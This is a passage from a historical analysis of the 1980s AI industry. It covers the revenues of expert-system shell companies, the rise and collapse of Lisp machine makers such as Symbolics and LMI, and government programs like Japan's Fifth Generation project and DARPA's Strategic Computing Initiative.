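All four had expected to make their money from software. An extra copy of a program costs almost nothing to make, so a software company's profits can grow much faster than its payroll, while a consulting firm has to hire more people to earn more. But in the second half of 1985, half of Teknowledge's sales came from services and only a quarter from software. Carnegie Group got 90 percent of its revenue from custom work in 1986. At Inference, consulting was the only profitable part of the business from 1988 to 1990.

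Investors valued expert-system companies highly in 1986. When Teknowledge went public that March, its share price was 81 times its annualized operating earnings per share. IntelliCorp traded that year at about 50 times the earnings investors hoped it would make. IntelliCorp was the largest of the four companies, with revenue of $18.6 million in the year to June 1986, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article *Software Gang Puts 'Experts' in the Office*. In 1989 it earned almost $1 million on revenue of $22 million, which had grown about 6 percent a year since 1986. That was its last profitable year, according to the 1999 thesis. Teknowledge lost $10 million on revenue of $14 million in 1988, and Carnegie Group had not yet made a profit by 1989.

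Still, Haigh told the Computer History Museum meeting that most of these firms had real customers and had grown to revenues of $10 million to $30 million before they ran into trouble. This surprised him, because he had expected to hear about venture-funded companies that never had a real business.

### Why an empty shell was hard to sell

At about four hours per rule, the rate for the engineering program SACON, a system of 500 rules takes 2,000 hours, about a year's work for one person. If the year costs $100,000, the choice of shell changes the total as follows:

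| Shell | Price | Cost with 500 rules | Shell's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| KEE | $60,000 | $160,000 | 38% |
| M.1 | $12,000 | $112,000 | 11% |
| VP-Expert | $99 | about $100,000 | 0.1% |

VP-Expert was a cheap shell from Paperback Software that was taking customers from Teknowledge by 1988. The calculation leaves out hardware, training and upkeep, and a better shell might have shortened the work. But even if a supplier gave its shell away, the customer would still face most of the cost. Feigenbaum, who helped found both Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, said in 2018, "We were selling reasoning, not answers." He also recalled that in 1987 he asked the head of Fujitsu Laboratories what he should tell Americans about the company's experience with expert systems, and was told that it was too hard to get the knowledge.

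Better tools might have helped with that, but many customers could not use the ones they had. Douglas Lenat, an AI researcher on Inference's advisory board, told the same meeting that the first thing customers did with ART was turn off its advanced features, because they did not understand them. The remaining features were too limited to make their projects profitable.

In 1985, Palladian Software tried to solve this problem by selling a shell with the knowledge already in it. Its program for evaluating corporate investments contained the expertise of professors at MIT's business school and cost $95,000. Palladian raised more than $20 million in venture capital, but its annual revenue probably never exceeded $3 million, and it closed in 1989. Its second product, for planning factory operations, started at $136,000. Carnegie Group bought the product for $30,000 in 1987 and by 1990 was selling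 a version for personal computers at $4,000. Palladian's founder, Philip Cooper, later blamed the price and the company's dependence on Lisp and specialized workstations. Phillips suspects that academic knowledge was also the wrong kind to sell to managers.

So a ready-made expert system needed more than a filled knowledge base. It had to contain knowledge that many customers shared, and it had to run on machines they already owned. Inference finally had such a product with its software for customer-service call centers. The software grew out of the company's work on case-based reasoning, which looks up similar past cases and depends less on rules from specialists. The call-center business did well enough to go public in 1995. By then, Inference had put its rule-based tools into a separate company.

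Some founders blamed management for the failure. IntelliCorp went through five chief executives, according to Denny Brown of Teknowledge. Peter Friedland, another IntelliCorp founder, argued in 2018 that any of the companies would have survived with a leader as good as Larry Ellison, who built Oracle. Haigh replied that the database market would have made somebody very rich even without Ellison. Paul Harmon, who published a newsletter on the industry, pointed out that sellers of tools for mainframes and personal computers did not come from universities, yet their market faded at about the same time. He concluded that there had never been enough demand. The founders present rejected this and reasonably argued that demand depends on how usable a product is. But Harmon's comparison is evidence against bad management as the main cause, because so many different managers would be unlikely to fail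 at once by coincidence.

### What the market estimates counted

Figures for the size of the AI market in the 1980s differ enormously, mostly because they measure different things.

| Figure | Year | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few million dollars | 1980 | The AI industry | Russell and Norvig |
| $74 million | 1985 | Expert-system sales | Phillips |
| About $1 billion | 1985 | Investment | Senator |
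| About $400 million | 1986 or 1990 | Revenue of the AI industry | Phillips |
| Billions of dollars | 1988 | Expert systems, vision systems, robots, and specialized software and hardware | Russell and Norvig |

Phillips warns that even reputable magazines printed very different numbers for the same year. Her $400 million is an average, and it is unclear from her wording whether it refers to 1986 or 1990. Either way, it is far below the 1986 forecasts for the 1990 AI market, which ranged from $2 billion to $12 billion.

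The growth "from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions" is hard to interpret because the later figure includes robots. Monash notes in another post on Software Memories that the robotics industry is much older than the other AI businesses, which were new when he became an analyst in 1981. If the 1980 figure excludes robots, part of the growth comes only from a change in definition. Even if the two figures are comparable, they cover several industries, including expert systems.

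The $1 billion for 1985 is nearly 14 times that year's sales of expert systems. Senator describes it as investment, in a passage on commercial interest in expert systems that also mentions systems developed for internal use. Wages inside corporations could explain much of the gap. If 500 companies each employed five people at $100,000, they would have spent $250 million a year without buying any software. Specialized computers and research contracts would add more. Both figures can therefore be roughly right, but the larger one doesn't show what suppliers earned from expert systems.

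The $74 million fits with what is known about individual companies. IntelliCorp, the largest of the four, had revenue of $18.6 million, so together they took in at most $74.4 million in 1986, and probably much less. Smaller suppliers and any expert-system sales by computer makers made up the rest of the market. Monash also recalls that the expert-systems business "never grew to be very large" and got more attention than it deserved. He has no reason to play it down, since he earned investment-banking fees by steering people into Teknowledge and other AI investments that lost money.

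The boom also passes on the second indicator, money and new firms. Companies that sold expert systems hardly existed in 1980. A few years later Peter Hart, who started one himself, had the impression that a new one was forming every week. Their customers included carmakers, insurers and banks as well as AI laboratories. But at $74 million the industry was small, and it did not grow as expected. To reach the forecast of $800 million by 1990, expert-system sales had to grow about 61 percent a year, ten times the rate IntelliCorp managed after 1986.

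### Did customers pay for the next round?

By 1986 the four companies had raised about $72 million from investors, nearly as much as all customers spent on expert systems in 1985. Some of the investors were also customers. In a typical agreement, as the *Los Angeles Times* described it in August 1986, a large corporation bought stock in the supplier, took a seat on its board and agreed to use its products. General Motors, Procter & Gamble, Nynex and the machinery maker FMC together put $14.3 million into Teknowledge, and General Motors used Teknowledge's programs to train dealers and to design more efficient electric motors. Some of these purchases were surely useful, but sales to part-owners are weaker evidence of demand than sales to unrelated customers.

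Government money had a similar effect. NASA was Inference's first customer, and Inference co-founder Chuck Williams told Phillips that government sponsorship had created an artificial market for tools, which drove the early success of all four companies. Brad Allen, also of Inference, said in 2018 that federal money had badly distorted their picture of demand. Inference depended less on military research money than its rivals did, which helped it when DARPA cut back. Carnegie Group lost its defense work, which had provided 40 percent of its revenue, in 1992 and then laid off a fifth of its staff.

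Many commercial customers were only experimenting. Allen recalled that Inference was taking in a million dollars a month almost as soon as it began shipping its product. He called this success an illusion because the buyers were all early adopters. Once they had learned what the technology could do, they decided it was too expensive or chose to do the work themselves.

None of these accounts divides the $74 million between working systems, trials and government contracts. Customers with working systems probably supplied less than half of the four shell companies' revenue. If most buyers had put their systems into service, they would probably have bought more copies of the shells as they built more systems. But IntelliCorp's revenue barely grew in the years when DuPont and IBM reported rapid increases in the number of systems they used.

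The boom therefore fails the eighth indicator, which is whether demand financed further investment without subsidy. Relational databases passed because every new application gave a customer another reason to pay the database supplier. Companies that used expert systems kept most of the gains themselves. If their own estimates are right, DEC and DuPont could pay for new systems with the savings from earlier ones, but they needed little from the companies that sold expert-system shells to build them. Inference, which had tried from the start to sell applications to businesses, raised around $30 million in venture capital over at least eight rounds.

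## Why was there a market for Lisp machines, and why did it collapse?

A Lisp machine was a single-user workstation with hardware designed to run the programming language Lisp. Many early expert-system tools, including the first version of IntelliCorp's shell KEE, depended on these machines. In 1985 the market for Lisp machines was worth about $85 million, according to Phillips, more than the $74 million in expert-system sales that year. By early 1993 both companies that had started the business were bankrupt.

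### Why Lisp was slow on ordinary computers

Lisp stores almost everything as lists, including the programs themselves. A list is a chain of cells, and each cell holds two addresses, one for an item and one for the next cell. This suits AI research because a program can build structures whose size and shape nobody knew in advance, and can write another program and run it. But computers of about 1980 ran Lisp badly, for three main reasons.

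Lisp ran slowly on ordinary computers partly because it had to check types while the program ran. In most languages of the time, the programmer declared which variables held whole numbers, so the compiler could turn an addition into a single machine instruction. A Lisp variable could hold a number, a word or a list, and this could change during the run, so the program had to check what it was adding before each addition. *Takeuchi function of various types* (1984), a file of results from a four-year benchmark study at Stanford, shows how large the slowdown could be. The test, TAK, calls itself 63,609 times and does little except compare small numbers and subtract one. On a VAX-11/780, it took 7.7 seconds when the arithmetic had to handle any kind of number, and 2.1 seconds when the programmer declared that every number would be a small integer.

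Memory was another problem. Lisp programs constantly create and abandon lists, and a garbage collector automatically reclaims memory that the program can no longer reach. To do this, it has to follow every address in use, so it must distinguish addresses from numbers that happen to look like them. According to Gabriel's *Performance and Evaluation of Lisp Systems* (1985), the final report of the Stanford study, the VAX made this harder because its standard instruction for calling a function left return addresses with extra bits attached in an area that the collector had to search. DEC's own version of Lisp avoided the instruction altogether. With most garbage collectors, programs also paused noticeably during collection.

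The third reason was limited address space. Much AI research ran on DEC's PDP-10, whose 36-bit words held two 18-bit addresses, exactly enough for one Lisp cell. But 18 bits can number only 262,144 words, or about 1.2 million bytes. *Symbolics, Inc*, a 1998 MIT student paper by Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues, explains that longer addresses would have required two words per cell and drastic changes to the Lisp software. Researchers also had to share the machine. Dan Weinreb, a co-founder of the Lisp machine company Symbolics, recalls in *Rebuttal to Stallman's Story About The Formation of Symbolics and LMI* that fifteen people at MIT's AI laboratory used one computer with about two megabytes of memory.

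### What the special hardware did

Tom Knight, Richard Greenblatt and Jack Holloway started the Lisp machine project at that laboratory in 1974. A technical summary by Symbolics dates the first working machine, the CONS, to 1976 and its improved successor, the CADR, to 1978. The Symbolics 3600, which built on these machines, reached customers a few years later.

Every 36-bit word in the 3600 included a tag of four or eight bits that identified the type of data in the rest of the word. The processor checked these tags while performing an addition, whereas the earlier CADR checked types beforehand, which took longer. Programmers had no reason to declare number types on the 3600, and its compiler ignored such declarations.

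Tags also helped the garbage collector, since they showed which words were addresses. Symbolics added instructions that only a garbage collector would use. David Moon, one of its engineers, then wrote a collector that concentrated on short-lived objects. Russell Noftsker, who ran the company for most of its early years, claimed that programs ran faster with this collector than without it. That is possible, because a collector that packs live data together reduces disk accesses.

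Both machines relied on microcode, a layer of small steps inside the processor that carry out each instruction. The CADR's designers could rewrite its microcode to give it instructions that matched common Lisp operations, which made programs much more compact. Graylin and colleagues reproduce a comparison from Knight's thesis in which a short factorial function takes 160 bits on the CADR and 576 bits on the PDP-10.

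Addresses grew from 18 bits on the PDP-10 to 24 on the CADR and 28 on the 3600, enough for 256 million words. The 3600's system software filled about five million of them, roughly twenty times what a PDP-10 program could address.

In March 1983 a 3600 ran TAK in 0.59 seconds with all type checks on, 13 times as fast as the VAX using general arithmetic but only 3.6 times as fast as the VAX using declared integers. When the VAX compiler also took a shortcut in how functions called each other, the VAX needed 1.1 seconds, less than twice as long as the 3600. The special hardware was worth most to programmers who wanted speed without giving up the checks and the freedom to change a program while it ran.

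Researchers wanted that freedom because they seldom knew at the start what their program would look like. On a Lisp machine, a programmer could stop a program when it hit an error, correct the faulty function and continue from the same point. Symbolics wrote its entire operating system in Lisp and for many years let customers read and change it. The machines had windows, a mouse and an online manual with links when most computer users still worked at text terminals. Noftsker said that a Lisp programmer was ten times as productive on a Symbolics machine as on the alternatives. This is a seller's estimate, although former customers remained very attached to the machines.

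### Two companies from one laboratory

By 1980 the MIT group had built about 25 more machines, and laboratories elsewhere were asking for them. MIT did not want to become a manufacturer. Greenblatt proposed a company with no outside investors and himself in charge, but most of his colleagues doubted that he could run one. He founded Lisp Machines Inc. (LMI), and many of the others joined Noftsker at Symbolics, which took venture capital from the start.

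LMI sold about a dozen CADRs in its first year at $100,000 each. It built every machine by hand and had sold only 23 by the end of 1983. That year Greenblatt accepted outside money after all, and by November 1985 LMI had raised $40 million. It had 170 employees and 1984 sales of $10 million, but had not made a profit since 1980.

Symbolics grew much faster despite its own production trouble. Its 3600 was due in July 1982 and still not ready that November. The company had 300 employees by early 1984, went public that November, and later grew to more than 1,000 employees.

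Two large corporations, Texas Instruments and Xerox, also entered the market. Texas Instruments bought a quarter of LMI in 1983, lost patience with LMI's manufacturing problems and licensed its design to build its own machine, the Explorer. Texas Instruments then won an order for 400 machines from MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science at a price that neither start-up could match. In 1985 it signed a three-year, $42 million contract with the computer maker Sperry. Xerox used designs from its own research center and sold its machines for much less, $9,995 for the 1185 and $15,865 for the 1186.

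Phillips gives market shares for 1986, when the whole market was worth $200 million. The shares come from a trade magazine published that August, so they must be partly projected.

| Maker | Share of 1986 market | Implied sales |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolics | 58% | $116 million |
| LMI | 13% | $26 million |
| Texas Instruments | 12% | $24 million |
| Xerox | 9% | $18 million |
| Others | 8% | $16 million |

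The figure for Symbolics is close to the $114 million in revenue the company reported for fiscal 1986. The other figures are harder to check, and LMI's looks high for a company that was about to run out of money.

Xerox's small share is surprising given its low prices. Xerox's research center, PARC, timed one function and found that a Symbolics 3600 ran it 2.3 times as fast as the Xerox 1186 (Daybreak). Most buyers evidently preferred to pay more for a faster machine and Symbolics's software, and many were also spending grant money.

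### Who bought them?

Harvey Newquist, who wrote an annual report on the AI industry, counted about 7,000 Lisp machines in the world in 1988 and suggested they might outnumber experienced Lisp programmers. Weinreb calls the comparison hyperbole. Phillips reports that Symbolics built between 1,000 and 2,000 units of its 3600 model, but this figure probably covers only the original version. Symbolics's product revenue in fiscal 1986 alone equaled sales of about 1,000 machines at $100,000 each.

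Research laboratories and defense contractors probably bought well over half of all Lisp machines, though no reliable percentage exists. Senator writes that research laboratories were the main buyers. MIT ordered 400 Explorers for a single laboratory, which would be nearly 6 percent of the 1988 world total if Texas Instruments delivered all of them. The *KSL Brochure* lists 34 Explorers and two Symbolics machines late in the decade at Stanford's KSL, the laboratory that grew out of Feigenbaum's group.

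Public money paid for many of these purchases. Noftsker told Graylin and colleagues that many customers had funding from the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile-defense program nicknamed Star Wars. Weinreb doubts this but agrees that DARPA research grants ultimately paid for many of the machines. They disagree about which defense budget the money came from, but this matters little to whether the market could survive without public money.

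Symbolics knew it needed other customers. Weinreb divides its market into people who wrote software on the machines and people who ran software written by others. The company did very well with the first group, but only so many programmers wanted to work in Lisp. To reach the second, larger group, it hoped other firms would build products on its machines. Only ICAD, a computer-aided design firm, ever made an advanced product that ran on nothing else. A few large companies did run expert systems on Symbolics hardware, including American Express with its Authorizer's Assistant.

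### The race with ordinary workstations

Sun and Apollo sold general-purpose workstations with standard processors, at first the Motorola 68000. The 68000 was poorly suited to Lisp because separating a tag from the data took more work than on a VAX. Gabriel found that it ran a C version of TAK in 71 percent of the VAX's time, but he estimated that it would run Lisp at about 40 percent of the VAX's speed.

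Even so, workstations were competitive on small tests by 1982. *Best times for each machine/dialect*, a list from August of that year, gives 1.68 seconds for the TAK benchmark on an Apollo workstation. The LM-2, the CADR-like machine that Symbolics was then selling, took 2.9 seconds. Lisp machines regained the lead with the Symbolics 3600.

The next table compares speed per dollar. The 1982 price of $100,000 is LMI's for a CADR, and it also serves as a rough price for the 3600 in 1983. For 1988, Graylin and colleagues give $36,000 for the cheapest machine in the 3600 series and $14,000 for a basic Sun. The time of 0.43 seconds comes from Northeastern University's *Description of Benchmarks*, and the calculation assumes that the cheapest model was that fast. The benchmark files contain no workstation prices and end before 1987, so the last row shows how fast a workstation had to be to match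 the Lisp machine's speed per dollar.

| | 1982 | 1983–84 | 1987–88 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lisp machine | CADR | Symbolics 3600 | Symbolics 3600 series |
| Time for TAK | 3.1 seconds | 0.59 seconds | 0.43 seconds |
| Price | $100,000 | about $100,000 | $36,000 |
| Runs of TAK per second for $100,000 | 0.32 | 1.7 | 6.5 |
| Workstation | Apollo, 1.68 seconds | Sun I, 2.6 seconds | Sun, $14,000 |
| Workstation matches it if | it costs $185,000 or less | it costs $23,000 or less | it runs TAK in 1.1 seconds or less |

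In 1982 the Apollo was clearly better value on this test, since $185,000 is more than even Symbolics charged. By 1984 the result depended on the exact price of a Sun. By 1988 a Sun needed only 39 percent of the Symbolics machine's speed to match it on value, which was about 2.4 times the speed of the 1984 Sun.

Suns very probably came to match Symbolics machines on Lisp speed for the money. During the four years of Gabriel's study, some Lisp systems became two to three times as fast overall as their programmers used his results to find weak spots. Similar software improvements could have closed most or all of the gap on the old Sun hardware, and Sun had also replaced the Motorola 68000 with the faster 68020. Knight remembered a smaller price difference, with Symbolics machines costing about twice as much as Suns. At that ratio, the Sun had to run TAK in 0.86 seconds, three times as fast as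 in 1984, which is still plausible with both a better compiler and a new processor.

TAK is a weak test of Lisp machines because it fits in a tiny amount of memory and creates no lists, so it doesn't test two of the three problems they were built to solve. Weinreb wrote in a 1981 message, preserved in the file of results, that people generally seemed to think the test worthless because it was so small, though he saw some value in it. An early workstation would have handled a large expert system much less well than it handled TAK, so the 1982 column makes Lisp machines look worse than they were in practice. By 1988 this bias mattered less because ordinary workstations had much more memory, and Weinreb says that Lisp on them had become "good enough for most purposes".

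The speed per dollar of Lisp machines also rose about twentyfold in six years, on the table's figures. They lost because their makers had to fund that improvement from a much smaller market. For illustration, if a new processor costs $20 million to design, a company that sells 2,000 machines must recover $10,000 on each, while a chip maker that sells 200,000 chips must recover only $100. Sun could buy chips whose development many other customers had helped pay for, while Symbolics designed its own processors, built its own monitors, and wrote its own networking and e-mail software. In 1987 Symbolics spent twice the industry average on research and development, and its next generation of machines was still about two years late.

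Buyers also wanted to run other software. A growing number of Unix programs ran on Suns and Apollos, but Symbolics machines needed their own versions. Expert systems in business usually needed data from company databases, and Noftsker admitted that a well-written database ran faster on a VAX than on his machines.

The price difference grew when a company wanted to give its staff a finished expert system. A laboratory with three programmers could justify three expensive machines. Equipping 50 desks to run a program would have cost $1.8 million with the cheapest Symbolics machines and $700,000 with Suns, which could also do other work. Symbolics had worked with Intel on a way to run finished Lisp programs on cheap computers, but its board cancelled the project in the mid-1980s to save money.

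### The decline after 1986

LMI filed for bankruptcy on April 1, 1987. The hardware collapse is usually dated to that year, but the market took several years to disappear. Graylin and colleagues give Symbolics's revenue from its peak:

| Fiscal year | Products | Services | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | $101.6 million | $12.6 million | $114.2 million |
| 1987 | $82.1 million | $21.6 million | $103.7 million |
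| 1988 | $55.6 million | $25.5 million | $81.1 million |

Product revenue fell by 45 percent in two years. Lower prices account for some of the drop, since a Symbolics machine that cost $140,000 at the start of the decade cost about $40,000 by 1987. The company lost money every year from 1987 to 1989. It had signed ten-year office leases in 1986, expecting further growth, and could not find tenants for the space it no longer needed.

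Brian Sear, the president, wanted to sell the software separately from the hardware, which customers were asking for, but Noftsker wanted to keep building high-end machines. Both left in January 1988. Their successors cut the staff to 450 and put the company's Lisp chip on boards that plugged into Apple Macintoshes and Suns. Weinreb thinks these products came too late and says it had long been hard inside the company to question whether special hardware was still worth the price.

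The other makers left the market at about the same time. Xerox moved its Lisp business into a separate company in 1988 and shut it down in 1989. Texas Instruments dropped the Explorer early in 1991. That July, P. T. Withington of Symbolics conceded in *The Lisp Machine* (1991) that many makers had disappeared and standard processors had advanced, but he called rumors of the Lisp machine's death "greatly exaggerated". Symbolics filed for bankruptcy on January 28, 1993.

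Poor management made things worse at both start-ups, but it is less convincing as the main cause, because Texas Instruments and Xerox had plenty of capital and manufacturing experience and also left the market. Knight thought Symbolics's management was mediocre at best, but said the company would probably have struggled even with good managers. Cuts in defense research spending also hurt, but they would have done less damage if the machines had still been clearly better value than Suns.

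### Did expert systems fail with the machines?

Lisp machines strengthen the case that the boom was large by the second indicator, money and new firms. Symbolics raised more than $70 million in venture funding and LMI raised $40 million, together more than the $72 million that the four main shell companies had raised by 1986. The new hardware industry grew from almost nothing to $200 million a year in about six years. But meeting the indicator also requires customers outside the AI business, and most Lisp machine buyers were AI researchers.

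The Lisp machine market more clearly failed the eighth indicator, demand that finances the next round without subsidy. LMI tried at first to grow on its own sales, but from 1983 it relied on outside investors. Symbolics had substantial sales, but a large part came from customers spending research grants. When cheaper machines became adequate, neither company had enough ordinary business customers to sustain it.

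Customers could move expert systems to cheaper machines, and some did, so the hardware collapse does not prove that they had given up on the software. IntelliCorp adapted KEE to run on personal computers, and its revenue kept growing slowly until 1989, while Symbolics's product sales fell by almost half. Symbolics's own income from services doubled between 1986 and 1988, with growth in training and consulting. This suggests that customers were still interested in building Lisp programs.

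LMI's software group had developed PICON, an expert system for controlling industrial processes. In the summer of 1986, with LMI heading for bankruptcy, the group left and founded Gensym to build similar systems. Gensym went public in 1996, and by 1999 it had more than 250 employees and annual revenue of $35 million, over three times LMI's sales in 1984.

The timing also suggests that the hardware business had problems separate from the backlash against expert systems. Symbolics's product revenue was already falling in fiscal 1987, whereas Weinreb dates the general backlash to around 1988. The backlash then made recovery harder, because the promise of expert systems had led many customers to buy Symbolics machines.

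Cheaper computers did not save the companies that sold expert-system shells, though. Running the software on a Sun workstation did not ease the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck, and Haigh argues in Communications of the ACM that most customers struggled to develop the skills to use the software well.

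## What did governments fund in answer to Japan's Fifth Generation project, and what came of it?

Governments paid for many of the Lisp machines and supported the companies that sold shells. Some of the money came from programs that began after October 1981, when Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) announced the Fifth Generation project. The first four generations of computers had run on vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and, by the late 1970s, chips that held a whole processor. MITI wanted the fifth to reason from stored knowledge.

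### The Japanese bet

In 1982 MITI and Japan's computer makers set up a research institute, ICOT, to run the project, and the companies lent it staff. ICOT's *Aim of the Project* describes logical inference from a knowledge base as the core function of future computers. ICOT therefore designed its programming language and hardware around logic programming, in which a program consists of facts and rules and the computer works out how to use them.

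Suppose a program contains the facts that Anna is Ben's parent and Ben is Carla's parent, and a rule: X is Z's grandparent if X is the parent of some Y and Y is the parent of Z. A user asks who Carla's grandparent is. The computer matches this question to the rule's conclusion, which leaves two smaller questions: who is Carla's parent, and who is that person's parent? It matches the first to the fact about Ben and the second to the fact about Anna. Like MYCIN's engine, it works backward from a goal to the data. Each of the three matches is one logical inference, and ICOT measured its machines' speed in logical inferences per second.

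ICOT planned to get this speed from parallel computers, which use many processors at once. If five rules might answer a question, five processors can each try one. Questions that share an unknown are harder to divide up. In the example, a processor looking for the grandparent can do little until another has found that Carla's parent is Ben. The gain from extra processors therefore depends on how far a problem splits into independent parts.

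Logic-programming systems performed about 10,000 inferences per second in 1983, according to an American plan of that year. ICOT aimed for 100 million to one billion. It scheduled three years for basic tools, four for subsystems and three for a complete prototype, but took a year longer.

By 1992 the Fifth Generation project had built five models of parallel inference machine, the largest with 512 processors. The IPSJ Computer Museum, run by Japan's main computing society, calls the result the world's fastest and largest computer for processing knowledge. Reaching even the lower target of 100 million inferences per second required each of the 512 processors to average about 195,000, roughly 20 times the 1983 speed. Most of the planned improvement therefore had to come from parallel processing. But inferences per second measure only how fast a machine applies the rules it has. People still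 had to write those rules, so hitting the target would have done little to ease the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck.

Wolfgang Bibel, a German specialist in automated reasoning, assessed the project in June 1992 in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (Bibel, 1992). He praised its use of logic as a single framework for designing hardware and software together, and the large gains in speed from parallel processing. But he wrote that its economic impact so far was "probably close to zero". Bibel thought economic impact was an unfair test of basic research, whose benefits might be enormous in the long run, and said the public had mistaken a broad vision of knowledge engineering for the project's final targets. As a logic specialist, he was likely to favor the approach, so his admission about the economic results carries more weight than his praise.

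Phillips draws on two books about Japanese computing that attribute the disappointing outcome to inflated expectations, the difficulty of setting up an unfamiliar kind of laboratory in Japan, and a lack of enthusiasm among researchers. One of the books suggests that the project's real motive was practical, because computers designed in the West handled Japanese writing badly.

### What Japan spent

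Estimates of the Fifth Generation budget differ mainly because sources mix planned with actual spending and convert yen at different rates. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the investment at ¥54.15 billion ($416.54 million) and the staff at about 100 young engineers. The IPSJ Computer Museum also gives about ¥54 billion, over 11 years. Akarinohon's encyclopedia entry, *Fifth Generation Computer*, gives just under ¥57 billion for a slightly longer period, 1982 to 1994.

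The yen totals are close, but the encyclopedia entry converts the larger one to only $320 million. That implies about 178 yen to the dollar, while Ishikawa's conversion implies 130. The dollar was worth well over 200 yen when the project began and much less when it ended, so no single exchange rate is right for the whole period.

The larger dollar figures are for planned spending. *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018) gives $500 million, citing a Japanese planning report from 1981, before the work started. *A Brief History of AI* (Toosi, Saboury and colleagues, 2022) puts the ten-year plan at more than $1.3 billion without citing a source. That figure is probably the original plan in recent prices, since a common estimate of the plan is $450 million, and adjusting for the roughly 2.8-fold rise in American consumer prices between 1981 and 2020 gives about $1.3 billion. Actual spending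 was about ¥54 billion, or ¥5 billion a year.

### How the alarm spread

Feigenbaum knew the project well, since its planners had consulted him and based it loosely on his expert systems. He gave an invited speech at the Tokyo conference in October 1981, where he praised the project and called for more international collaboration. Garvey writes that after returning, Feigenbaum toured American computer science departments at his own expense to warn about the project.

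In 1983 Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*. They argued that knowledge was becoming more important to a nation's wealth than raw materials, and that Japan, which had few raw materials, had to seek control of the knowledge industry. They believed that if Japan succeeded, it would become the world's dominant industrial power. They wanted the United States to answer with a large, concentrated project, which they compared to the space shuttle program.

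This argument is weakest where it moves from what Japan needed to what it was about to achieve. Garvey points out that the Fifth Generation was basic research with no plan for commercial products. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum objected in a review that, 25 years earlier, American AI researchers had described nearly identical abilities as almost within reach. Feigenbaum also had an interest in the outcome, and his companies Teknowledge and IntelliCorp later won contracts under DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative. That is a reason to look for independent support for his claims, though it does not show that he was insincere.

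According to *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), computer scientists mocked him as "chicken little", while Congress treated him as a prophet. He told a House committee that the arrival of reasoning machines was inevitable and recommended DARPA as one of the agencies that could respond to Japan. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a senior aide to another House committee, told DARPA's director that the agency seemed indifferent to the Japanese threat. DARPA had asked for $50 million to start its program, and Battista thought it should spend substantially more.

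The American programs began before the book was published, although Garvey presents them as a response that came within months. The computer executives who created the industrial consortium MCC first met in early 1982, and DARPA had a written proposal that September. The news from Tokyo and Feigenbaum's lobbying could have influenced both programs. The book's main effect was on Congress. Feigenbaum later said it had won over congressional staff and helped to sell DARPA's program.

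### DARPA's sales pitch

DARPA commissioned Alex Roland and Philip Shiman to write a history of Strategic Computing, but withdrew its support before they finished. They never gained full access to the agency's files, though they interviewed many of the participants and found documents in former employees' attics and garages. They trace the program to Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, and Robert Cooper, who became the agency's director in 1981.

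Kahn had reasons for the program that did not depend on Japan. DARPA had cut its support for basic computer research in the mid-1970s, and he wanted to restore it. He also believed that chip design, parallel computers and AI were all ready for major advances. But his September 1982 proposal justified the spending as a response to competition from Japan. He wrote that the Japanese had overtaken the United States in memory chips within a decade and could do the same in AI.

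His next version, in May 1983, named the Soviet Union as the rival instead. The program still centered on chips, parallel computers and AI. Cooper and Kahn had visited Japan and concluded that its researchers were far behind and on the wrong path. Cooper thought the Fifth Generation was mainly an attempt at machine translation and no great danger, but Roland and Shiman describe the project as a "potent political lever" for getting new money from Congress.

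The two men disagreed about how to sell the program. Kahn wanted to fund research and let uses emerge, and compared demands for specific results to asking Lewis and Clark what they were going to find. Cooper thought Congress would pay only for products it could picture. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* credits Cooper with understanding that a bigger budget required this kind of pitch. While Kahn was in the hospital in September 1983, Cooper had Kahn's plan rewritten around three military applications. Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology* lists these as robotic vehicles for the Army, a "pilot's associate" for the Air Force, and battle management software for the Navy.

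DARPA spent an extra $1 billion on the program between 1983 and 1993, but much of this was not for AI. The May 1983 version of the plan budgeted $689 million for the first phase, of which $130.5 million, or 19 percent, was for applications. The rest covered chips, computer architecture, AI software, and shared services such as access to networks and chip factories. The final plan named four areas of AI research: vision, speech, natural language, and expert systems.

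### What the plan assumed was ready

The final plan, dated October 28, 1983, set precise targets. The vehicle was to drive itself 50 kilometers across country at up to 60 kilometers an hour, scout a target and report back. It had to plan a route, recognize landmarks and avoid obstacles. DARPA estimated what this would require:

| | Available in 1983 | Needed for the vehicle | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
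| Rules in the expert system | about 2,000 | about 6,500 | 3 times |
| Rules applied per second | 50–100 | 7,000 | 70–140 times |
| Instructions per second for vision | 30–40 million | 10–100 billion | 250–3,300 times |

The computer also had to fit into 6 to 15 cubic feet, weigh no more than 500 pounds and use less than a kilowatt of power. Battle management called for an expert system of some 20,000 rules, ten times the size of those available. The system was to estimate the position and strength of enemy and friendly forces, propose and simulate strikes, and draft the orders. The pilot's associate was to help with everything from navigation to tactics. An earlier version of the plan promised speech recognition with a vocabulary of 10,000 words in an office and 500 in a noisy place such as a cockpit.

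For the vehicle, the plan asked for thousands of times more computing power but only about three times as many rules, so it treated the problem mainly as a shortage of speed. Haigh similarly argues in Communications of the ACM that DARPA assumed existing methods for expert systems, language and vision would work on a large scale once the hardware improved. If those methods were inadequate, faster chips would not fix them. For example, a vision program that mistook a shadow for a ditch would still do so on a faster chip.

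The schedule was also risky because engineers had to start designing the three applications before the research they depended on had produced anything. They could either wait for the research or build with products already on the market, in which case the applications would not test the new technology. According to a July 1983 draft, success depended on "technological breakthroughs", and nobody could plan when those would happen.

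The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, endorsed the applications in December 1984, but two of its members dissented. Both doubted that AI was as close to practical use as DARPA claimed. Frederick Brooks, who had led the software development for IBM's System/360 computers, thought the plan favored "the glamorous and speculative" over work that could succeed, and feared that it would waste a generation of young scientists. Robert Everett, who had helped create the country's computerized air-defense system, doubted that the military mainly needed more computing power. He wanted "much better understanding of the problems we are trying to solve".

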